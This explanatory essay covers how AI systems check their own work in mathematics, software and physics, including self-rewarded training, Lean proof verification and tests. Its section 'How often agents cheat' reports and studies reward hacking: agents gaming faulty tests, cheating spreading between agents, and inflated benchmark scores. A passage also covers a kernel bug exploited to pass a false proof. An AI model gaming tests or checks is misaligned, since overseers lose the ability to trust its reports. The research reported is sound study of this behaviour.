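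Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation of how a shared error takes over. In a simplified model, each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, + and −, and $z_i$ measures the preference for + on problem $i$. Training changes it at the rate

$$\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\overline{F}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $F$ is the push towards the model's currently most likely answer, $\overline{F}$ is the average push over all problems, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly a shared habit, such as a tendency to give a certain number, affects each answer. If the model answers + with probability $p$ and takes three votes, $F=p(1-p)(2p-1)$.

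The first term moves the answer to each problem towards the one favoured for that problem, and it weakens as the number of problems grows. The second term moves all the answers in the same direction and does not weaken. If each answer is favoured on half the problems, $\overline{F}$ starts at zero, but a slight imbalance can grow while the model is undecided, with $p$ between about 21% and 79%. With few problems, the model settles on separate answers before the imbalance becomes large. With many, the imbalance becomes large first, and the model ends up giving the same answer to every problem.

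Ding tested this in a small neural network. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. The theory ranked training runs by risk but underestimated how often they would fail, so its formula is more useful for explaining collapse than for setting a safety limit.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to also take votes on reworded versions of each question so that the votes depend less on a single habit of the model. In tests with three Qwen models, the accuracy of these votes stayed stable while that of ordinary majority votes fell sharply.

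### Sharpening and its limits

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) gives a general account of what a model can gain from its own judgment. The paper defines a *self-reward* as any score that comes from the model itself, such as the probability it assigns to an answer or its rating of that answer. It defines *sharpening* as training the model to produce the answers with the highest self-reward. Sharpening creates no new information, but it can make knowledge the model already has easier to use.

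A model can recognise a good answer that it doesn't usually give. Suppose it begins a solution with step A 60% of the time and step B 40% of the time. After A, three endings are equally likely, so each complete solution has a probability of 20%. After B, it continues in one particular way 90% of the time, which gives that solution a probability of 36%. A program that picks the most likely step each time will start with A, although the most likely complete solution starts with B. Calculating the probability of a given solution is easy, but finding the most likely one can require a very long search. Sharpening does this search during training, so the model doesn't have to repeat it for every user.

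Huang and colleagues had a small Microsoft model, Phi-3.5-Mini, write 50 solutions to each problem, then trained it on the solution to which it assigned the highest probability. Accuracy rose by 19% in relative terms on MATH but by only 2% on GSM8K, compared with the original model choosing its most likely next word at each step. Probability is also a crude measure of quality. On GSM8K, selecting GPT-3.5's most probable answers favoured short ones that left out useful reasoning.

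This account implies two limits, the first of which is on finding good answers. Huang and colleagues prove that when a method learns from random samples, the number it needs grows with the average of $1/q$, where $q$ is the probability that the model gives the answer with the highest self-reward. They also show that a method that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid this dependence on $1/q$, but only under strong assumptions about the model.

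The second limit is how well the model judges answers. If it gives its highest score to a wrong answer, better sharpening makes it give that answer more consistently. Label-free training should therefore work best where models judge well, and an experiment by He and colleagues fits this. They used a model's own verdicts as the reward on Countdown, a puzzle like the Game of 24, where checking an answer takes only simple arithmetic. A 1.7-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to over 80% without collapsing. A version without that earlier training succeeded with only one of the two prompts they tried.

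The rule that self-training creates no new information is less limiting in mathematics than it sounds. The axioms already determine which proofs are valid, so a model could in principle discover a great deal by reasoning from what it knows. It couldn't work out the melting point of a new alloy this way unless its training data or a theory it knows settled the question.

A model's judgment can also change, and what the model can improve depends on its earlier training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at first gained little from rewards based on its own answers. After more training on mathematical text and worked reasoning, the same kind of reward improved its results on new problems. However, the additional training material came from outside the model.

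DeepSeek's automatic labelling uses more computation to improve the grader's judgment. If one criticism has a 10% chance of finding a certain error, 64 independent criticisms have a 99.9% chance of finding it at least once. The grader can then learn to find in one attempt errors that previously took it many. But if the grader never detects a certain kind of error, all 64 criticisms will miss it. A proof with only that kind of error then gets full marks, and the next grader learns to give similar proofs full marks too.

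## Mathematics: proof checkers and what they leave open

A grader that reads proofs, such as DeepSeek's, can miss the same kind of error every time. A proof checker is much more reliable, but it works only when someone has written both the theorem and its proof in a formal language.

The quickest check is to compare a final answer with an answer key, but most mathematical research aims to prove general statements, so the proof itself needs checking.

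An *informal proof* uses ordinary language and leaves out steps that the author considers routine, which can hide mistakes. OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems in the First Proof challenge. dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after feedback from experts, the company said at least five were probably correct but one it had been confident about was wrong. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, which arises because no researcher can personally check every result.

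In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a *formal proof* as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The check involves so many steps that people generally use a computer to do it.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. This is a complete theorem in Lean:

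```
theorem swap (a b : ℕ) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The part before `:=` is the statement that $a+b=b+a$ for any natural numbers $a$ and $b$. The part after it is the proof, which applies a theorem that Lean already has.

Lean treats a statement as a *type*, a category of data like "whole number" or "text" in an ordinary programming language. A proof of the statement is an object of that type. Suppose $h$ is a proof of "if P, then Q" and $k$ is a proof of P. Lean treats $h$ as a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q, so applying $h$ to $k$ gives a proof of Q. If $k$ proved something that didn't match P, the types would conflict and Lean would reject the step. A long proof is a large expression made of steps like this.

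People and AI models usually don't write the whole expression themselves. They write short commands called tactics, which tell Lean to simplify a formula or argue by induction, and Lean builds the expression from them. A small program called the *kernel* then checks the expression. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), describes this as a trusted kernel checking untrusted proofs. The design suits AI well because the verdict doesn't depend on how the model found the proof.

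The kernel's rules differ in form from set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, but are about as safe. Logicians have shown that Lean's rules are free of contradiction if and only if standard set theory with an extra assumption about very large infinite sets is too. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove that exactly the same statements about whole numbers, and sets of whole numbers, are provable in both systems.

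Formal proofs used to take too much work for most research. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. Formal proofs now take less work because Mathlib, Lean's shared library, has nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite, and because AI systems can translate written proofs into Lean. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026, took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines.

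### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was an early demonstration that a model could learn to prove theorems with Lean's verdict as the reward. Its training worked as follows:

1. A language model translated about a million mathematics problems from ordinary language into Lean statements.
2. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement. It proposed a tactic, Lean applied it and returned whatever remained to be proved, and a search program explored the most promising sequences.
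3. When Lean accepted a complete proof, training made the steps in that proof more likely.
4. The improved model then tried the remaining problems again.

This required no answer key or human grading. Even a badly translated problem could be useful, because Lean still correctly checked AlphaProof's attempts to prove the statement as translated.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and another DeepMind system solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score. People translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them, partly because it trained on variations of the problems during the contest. DeepMind's paper on the result appeared in *Nature* in November 2025, according to Lean's list of milestones.

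A model can also reach this level without formal rewards. DeepSeek's model later did so with informal proofs, but its training depended on mathematicians' scores.

### Errors in the checker

A bug in a proof assistant's kernel could make it accept a false theorem, and a long search might find the bug. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar produced a "refutation" of the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it's even and tripling it and adding one when it's odd. The refutation passed both Lean's kernel and Nanoda, a separately written checker. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, explains that it exploited a bug in the kernel and that Nanoda somehow missed the error too. Paulson doesn't know of any case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

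Lean's developers have since added con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof of its own reliability. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the program under close human supervision (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts holds in a version of set theory, provided that this version is consistent. This addresses Paulson's objection better than another ordinary checker would, because it rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's checking method.

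A bug in the software that turns con-leche's code into a running program could still make it go wrong. The developers therefore wrote a second version, con-ron, in the programming language Rust, which is unlikely to be affected by the same bug. The verification is still somewhat circular because Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof.

It is not clear that AI systems exploit such bugs on their own initiative. Breitner, who supervised con-leche's development, has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). But the experiments on reward hacking found that training can teach a model to exploit a faulty check, so precautions make sense. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead. For both, it recommends the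 tool `comparator`, which checks that the proved theorem matches one in a separate, trusted file.

### Errors in the statement

Even a perfect kernel shows only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ from what its author meant. Subtraction is a simple example. In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another always gives a natural number, and these can't be negative, so $2-3=0$. Suppose someone writes that, for all natural numbers $a$ and $b$,

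$$a-b+b=a.$$

The equation $(a-b)+b=a$ is always true in ordinary arithmetic. But if $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 3, Lean calculates $0+3=3$ instead of 2, and the equation fails whenever $a$ is less than $b$. Adding the condition $b\le a$ would fix it, as would using integers, for which Lean gives $2-3=-1$.

This mistake makes a true claim false, so the author will probably notice that no proof works. The opposite mistake, which makes a false claim true, is easier to miss. The claim that $a-b$ is never negative is false in ordinary arithmetic, but Lean will accept a proof of it for natural numbers. A statement with contradictory assumptions is worse still, because any conclusion follows from them.

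The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to interpreting such claims, gives this flawed version of Fermat's Last Theorem: $a^n+b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for natural numbers when $n$ is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$, so the statement is false. A model asked to prove or disprove it could give a valid one-line disproof that has nothing to do with Fermat's actual theorem.

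Errors like this matter most when real solutions are rare. Suppose 1,000 open problems have formal statements, and 50 of those statements contain a mistake that makes them easy. A model that settles all 50, and 3% of the rest, will produce about 78 accepted proofs. About 64% of those proofs will be for the wrong statement, even though the kernel made no errors.

An expert can spot the mistake in the two lines about Fermat, but some theorems depend on far longer definitions. One is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. In 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of it. According to the Xena post, about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what the formal theorem means, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the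 most intricate ones.

According to the post, the best evidence that the theorem was stated correctly is that Axiom's system could prove it. If a definition had left out one of the groups by mistake, the theorem would be false and have no proof. This argument is weaker for the opposite error, since a definition that was too broad could make the theorem easier to prove.

Some projects now aim to formalise all known mathematics. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support the goal in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* but warn that a rushed effort would probably do lasting damage. For example, a wrong definition in a shared library can change the meaning of every theorem that uses it.

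### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Several major results in the autumn of 2026 came with Lean proofs, but mathematicians had examined them to very different degrees.

| Result | Lean | Mathematicians |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Code for about 45% | Reviewing them; OpenAI withdrew three |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (OpenAI and Anthropic) | Both refutations formalised | Posted simpler proofs within days |
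| Riemann hypothesis | Several checkers accepted the proof | Checked the statement |
| Polynomial Hirsch conjecture | Accepted the disproof | Discussed it publicly |

OpenAI posted the manuscripts on October 6, with work by an unreleased model on 372 problems. It described 63% of these as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company says that the average result used about as much computing as three hours on ChatGPT Pro.

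A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated the argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. None of the three had a formal proof. Formalisation should prevent this kind of mistake, because Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on the faulty step.

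The withdrawals are only weak evidence that the formalised papers are more reliable. All three came from a single error, and about 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so the error could easily have occurred in that group by chance. Leech and colleagues add that 14 other papers needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.

A paper can also have Lean code without a formal proof of its main theorem. Of the 290 results with code, about 38 have code that does not even state the main theorem, according to the Xena post. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that every main theorem was formally proved, and it warned in its notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

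By mid-November, nobody had systematically checked whether the formal statements matched the papers, although the Xena post gives no reason to expect failures.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Hirsch conjecture

The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that solving 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes, in the worst case, at least about $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c$ above zero. Refuting it required an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$. OpenAI and Anthropic each announced such an algorithm in late October and formalised their results in Lean.

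*A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 without human input, writing 14 million tokens in the process. The algorithm also counts a formula's solutions, which is a harder problem than finding one. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

People still had to examine the formal statements, which must define what an algorithm is and how to count its steps. The day after OpenAI's announcement, outside experts were still reviewing its work (Popular AI, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, 2026). Within days, researchers had posted simpler proofs (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026), which are easier for people to follow and give the result support beyond the two companies' code.

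In November, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, and the disproof passed Lean's check. The conjecture was that, on a many-dimensional shape with flat faces, the number of edges needed to get from one corner to another is at most a polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Sophie Huiberts, 2026) and *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Gil Kalai, 2026) discuss the result.

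This disproof needs a general proof that distances in an infinite family of shapes outgrow every polynomial. A program could not have confirmed it by measuring one unusual shape, because some polynomial is large enough to bound the distances in any single shape.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from a simple known set, lie on one particular line. The zeta function encodes the distribution of prime numbers. If the hypothesis is true, it would give the best possible limit on how much the number of primes below a given size can differ from its expected value.

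On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof developed with Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that there was no conventional paper, only a four-page note and the Lean code. The code was 17 million lines long. Reading one line every five seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would take almost 12 years.

Volunteers verified it in about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they applied the four tests from the Xena post:

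1. **The statement is right.** Mathlib already contained a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers put Mathlib's version in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it.
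4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers accepted it. They worked from the exported proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

These tests cover the weaknesses described above unusually well, and the proof is correct. Its statement was also much easier to check than that of the classification of finite simple groups, because it uses definitions already in Mathlib. The second test may be the main practical difficulty. According to the Xena post, an attempt to run it on the similarly large proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran out of memory and required a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

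### Understanding and interest

Verifying the proof of the Riemann hypothesis did not require anyone to understand the argument. Mathematicians want to understand a proof partly because its methods may solve other problems, and the communities say in their statement that they look forward to mathematicians explaining this proof's new ideas. Anthropic's paper on 3-SAT carries the label "Human understanding: some parts". In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls its late October manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says it asked outside experts to organise groups to study them.

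A proof checker also doesn't measure whether a theorem is interesting. Lean accepts a proof that $1+1=2$ just as it would accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a simple program could produce true equations like $1+1=2$ forever. The autumn results attracted attention largely because mathematicians already considered the problems important. Leech and colleagues estimated the importance of OpenAI's release by counting how many of its results were on a list of the top 500 open problems, and found 90. AI systems had produced that ranking, so even this measure relied on model judgments.

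## Software: tests and the errors they miss

Very little software comes with a formal proof. Programmers usually check code by running it, which is so fast and takes so little compute that AI systems can search and train on programming tasks at a huge scale.

A program that crashes usually gives an error message, often with the line number where it failed. The computer can then restore the original files and try again within seconds. If each run of the tests takes a second, a hundred machines can do 360,000 runs in an hour.

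### What a passing test shows

The function below is meant to check whether a year is a leap year. The expression `year % 4` gives the remainder after dividing by 4, and each line that begins with `assert` is a test.

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

assert is_leap(2024) == True
assert is_leap(2023) == False
assert is_leap(2000) == True
```

All three tests pass, but the function also returns True for 1900, which was not a leap year. Years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. The test for 2000 doesn't catch the error because 2000 is divisible by 400, so the simpler rule also gives the right answer.

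The function is wrong for three years in every 400, or 0.75%. If we test it on $n$ random years, the chance that every test misses the error is $0.9925^n$. This is 47% for 100 tests and falls below 5% at about 400. In general, if a program passes $n$ tests on random inputs, we can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about $3/n$ of such inputs. Someone who knows the calendar would find the error with a single test, so the choice of tests can matter much more than their number.

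Trying every input is rarely possible, since even a function that takes two 64-bit numbers has $2^{128}$ possible inputs.

Programmers can also test the tests. Anthropic's guide to translating large programs with AI recommends running a test suite on deliberately broken code to confirm that the tests fail. The three tests above do badly on this check. If we change the 4 in the function to a 2, it treats every even year as a leap year, and all three tests still pass.

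### Proving a program correct

*Formal verification* means proving that a program meets a *specification*, a precise statement of what it should do, for every possible input. For the leap-year function, the specification would be

$$\text{leap}(y)\iff 4\mid y\ \text{ and }\ (100\nmid y\ \text{ or }\ 400\mid y),$$

where $4\mid y$ means that 4 divides $y$. No proof that the function above meets this specification exists, because the claim is false for 1900.

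As with theorems in Lean, the formal statement may not match what its author meant, for example because it leaves out something that seemed too obvious to state. Suppose we require a sorting program to return a list in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so we must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. These two conditions are much shorter than most sorting programs, which makes sorting a good candidate for formal verification. The proof checker con-leche is another good candidate, because "accepts only valid proofs" has a precise meaning.

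Most software has no specification like this. A complete specification for a web browser would have to define the correct response to every page and every click, and people would disagree about many of them. Formal verification leaves programmers with the hard work of deciding what the program should do. Tests require such decisions too, but a programmer can write a test for one example without settling the others.

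### Tests and the judgment of maintainers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 issues from real open-source projects. According to the research group Epoch AI, the benchmark runs two sets of tests on a model's proposed fix. The first set should fail before the fix and pass after it. The second should pass both times, which shows that the fix hasn't broken anything those tests cover.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares these tests with the judgment of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects. They reviewed 296 fixes by five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and 265 of these had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix.

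The maintainers also reviewed 47 fixes that people had written and the projects had accepted years earlier. They accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower on average than they did on the tests. About half of the fixes that passed the tests would not have been accepted, so the tests had a precision of only about 50% if "correct" means that a maintainer would accept the fix.

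Some rejected fixes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke other code or failed to solve the original problem.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the 68% figure is based on only 47 human fixes and could easily be off by 13 points in either direction. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to criticism and try again. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable fixes, and expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems.

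The stricter standard also lowers estimates of a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. According to the blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?*, the 50% time horizon in METR's data falls from 50 minutes to 8 minutes when a fix must be good enough to accept. The post argues that acceptance rates had not improved for over a year. METR found weak evidence that acceptance rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but the result depended on which models it included, and five models are too few to settle the question.

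Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers often write a test to confirm one particular change, so it may reject a different solution that works equally well. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample: when the maintainers reviewed fixes that had failed the tests for 27 issues, they found a valid fix for only one issue.

The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and models have improved greatly since then. In July 2026, Snorkel AI (2026) reported results from its Senior SWE-Bench, which measures how often a model produces what the company calls a "tasteful" solution. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first, each succeeding on 33 tasks (34.7%). The three had only 13 of these tasks in common, and at least one of them succeeded on 55. Snorkel's tasks and standard differ from METR's, so these results don't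 show how the gap METR found has changed, but they suggest that good solutions remained much harder to produce than working ones.

### An existing program as the check

If a working program already exists, a model can compare its own version with the original. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a benchmark in which a model has to rebuild one of 25 programs without seeing the original code. The model can read the documentation and some example tests, and it can run the original on any input to see how the program behaves.

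The new program must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests. About a third of the tests are hidden from the model, so a program that works only on the visible ones will fail. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the program passes every test.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer working without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. The remaining error affected only a rarely used command, but it meant that they did not count as solutions. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56%, and that every model failed on the most complex programs.

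The programs are open source, so models may have seen the original code during training. Epoch AI found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed to rebuild others they had apparently memorised, so memorisation probably doesn't explain most of the results.

A fair test of this kind has to specify for the model what the program should do. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* argues that ProgramBench, a similar benchmark, is impossible to solve as designed. Models in ProgramBench get only a little documentation, access to the original program and none of the tests. MirrorCode includes example tests partly to show which features matter.

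### Translating Bun into Rust

The same approach has worked on widely used software. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, was originally about 535,000 lines of code in a programming language called Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how a team of AI agents translated it into another language, Rust, in 11 days in May 2026. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, used an early version of Claude Fable 5. He works at Anthropic, which owns Bun.

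About 64 copies of Claude worked at once, some writing code, some looking for mistakes in it, and some correcting them. They first translated every file, then worked through about 16,000 errors reported by the Rust compiler, the program that turns Rust code into machine instructions. After that, they fixed failing tests. The computing cost about $165,000, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed a year.

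Bun's tests were in TypeScript, not Zig, so they worked on both versions. On Linux, more than 60,000 tests made almost 1.4 million comparisons. The number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 within two days of the first full run. Sumner accepted the new version once every test passed on all six platforms.

Users and developers still found 19 errors that the translation had introduced. In one, a line of code ran in the debug version but not in the release version. Another cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, too few for some real projects. A third made the program print "oxfmtr" instead of "oxfmt". Sumner says all 19 have been fixed.

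Nineteen known errors in about a million lines is a very good result, though others may remain. The Rust version also fixes 128 bugs that the existing tests had missed and that are still present in the last release of the original Zig version.

heise online's *AI Porting* reports criticism that some old tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says that no tests were skipped or deleted, but this does not rule out edits. An edit can be legitimate. One test expected an error on deeply nested data, for example, but the new version used less memory and could read the data successfully. Someone has to examine each change to know whether it corrects a test or weakens it.

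Rust also provided a check that the tests could not. Many of Bun's earlier bugs came from using memory after the program had released it, or releasing it twice. Outside sections marked "unsafe", Rust's compiler rejects code that could do either, whatever the input, so it acts as a limited form of formal verification. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in unsafe sections, where the compiler can't give the full guarantee. In one case, the code compiled but would have released the same memory twice, and a copy of Claude found the error while reviewing it.

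Few projects have tests as thorough as Bun's. Anthropic's guide describes another translation, from Python to TypeScript, in which Mike Krieger had Claude run seven realistic tasks on both versions and compare the results. Claude then wrote a larger set of tests and spent four nights running them and fixing errors. The old program supplied the right answers, which makes these tests more trustworthy than ones a model writes for a new program.

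### How often agents cheat

A test suite is less useful if agents try to pass it without doing the work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents reward-hack on ordinary tasks. The table gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
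| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The last figure comes from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), which also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. The measure covers agents that overstep their limits in other ways as well as those that cheat on tests. But a difference this large means the same test suite can be much better evidence about one model's work than about another's.

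Cheating can greatly inflate test scores. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) examined 22 models on 23 cybersecurity exercises. The models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but solved 26.1% without cheating, so about 63% of passes were legitimate. Earlier audits of similar exercises had found cheating in 0.3% of records and 3.4% of successful attempts. Strict instructions reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but increased it in four models.

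Agents can also influence one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each programming problem had a faulty test that correct code would fail. The agents were told not to cheat, and an honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

The first experiments used an OpenAI model called GPT-5.6 Luna, and 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams also told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Once agents saw a teammate's cheating accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

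Catching the cheating did not fully stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 dishonest solutions, but 34% of the agents that then saw one of these solutions also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they received no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

These rates are not estimates for everyday work, because every problem had a faulty test and Vaid planted the first case of cheating in most experiments. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Still, the experiments show that tests that are too strict give agents a reason to cheat, in addition to rejecting good work.

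Better test design can help. Epoch AI told agents to try to cheat on MirrorCode, and none succeeded with the current set-up.

### Quality and human review

Even an honest agent with excellent tests can write code that is hard to maintain. It may copy the same calculation into five places, so a later change to one of them leaves the other four out of date. All the tests can pass when the agent finishes, and the problem appears only when somebody has to change the program.

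*Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) examines what happened after projects accepted code from five AI agents. It compares 6,774 changes by the agents with 5,044 by people in the same projects. The odds that a change later needed fixing were 1.62 times as high for the agents. If 10% of the human changes needed fixing, for example, about 15% of the agents' changes would. Agents and people may have worked on different kinds of task, so the comparison doesn't prove that the agents were worse programmers. When an agent's change was fixed, the same agent made the fix about 70% of the time.

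Tests can't show what the user wanted either. The leap-year function at the start of this section is correct for every year from 1901 to 2099. A programmer working with current payroll records might prefer it to a longer function that handles 1900, while a historian would need the longer one. The right choice depends on how people will use the program, which they may not have said.

For these reasons, most projects still rely on people to review changes, and the amount to review is growing quickly. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that over 40% of the changes people proposed in September 2026 on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, began with an AI agent's draft, up from 17% in March.

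Many of these proposals are poor. *Red Hat Funded a Report* (Rudra, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey which estimated that a quarter of proposed changes may be low-quality AI output. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that the number maintainers labelled this way peaked in May 2026, and that projects rarely accepted them. But quality has improved in at least one project. *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026) estimates that about 80% of the changes proposed to that project now involve AI, and reports that over the past year these went from mostly wrong to roughly right.

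Reading Bun's million new lines at 500 lines an hour would take one person 2,000 hours, or about a working year. Sumner instead compared a sample with the original code and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences. This was reasonable because Sumner had the original code and a very large test suite. A new feature has neither, so its reviewer has to work out what the code should do as well as whether it does it.

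The review time for each accepted change also depends on the share of proposals that are good. If a review takes 20 minutes and the maintainer accepts half the proposals, each accepted change takes 40 minutes of reviewing. If only one in ten is acceptable, it takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, and the maintainer could often write a small fix faster than that.

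## Physics and engineering: simulators and experiments

An AI system can test a program directly by running it. To test a design for an aircraft wing or a drug, it has to rely on an experiment or a *simulator*, a program that calculates how a physical system would behave. Much of theoretical physics needs neither, because it consists of mathematical derivations.

### Checking a derivation

Physicists usually check a derivation by looking at its units, by looking at simple limiting cases, and by comparing it with a numerical calculation. A pendulum of length $L$ takes about $2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$ to swing back and forth, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. This holds only for small swings. If the pendulum swings out to an angle of $\theta$ radians, a better approximation is

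$$T\approx2\pi\sqrt{\frac{L}{g}}\left(1+\frac{\theta^2}{16}\right).$$

Suppose a model mistakenly writes 8 instead of 16. The units are still right, since the formula still gives a time. The limiting case is right too, because both versions reduce to the simple formula as $\theta$ approaches zero. But a step-by-step simulation of the pendulum's motion shows that, at $\theta=1$, a swing takes 6.6% longer than the simple formula predicts. The correct version gives 6.3% and the wrong one gives 12.5%.

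A proof assistant would catch such errors more reliably, but physicists seldom use one. Their derivations often depend on approximations that nobody has justified rigorously. Even a formal proof would show only that a result follows from certain equations, and physicists would still need experiments to find out whether those equations describe nature.

Benchmarks avoid the problem by checking only the final answer. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes 71 unpublished challenges written by more than 50 physicists, who compare them to warm-up exercises for junior graduate students. Many results in physics are simple values such as 0, 1/2 or π, which a model could guess, so the physicists chose quantities with less predictable values. If an answer can take too many equivalent forms, the model submits a Python function and a program tests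 it on chosen inputs. According to Epoch AI, each challenge took more than 40 hours of expert review on average, or over 2,800 hours in total.

In September 2025, the best model, GPT-5, solved 5.7% of the challenges, or 12.6% when it could run code and search the web. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* with 35.7%, running without agent software.

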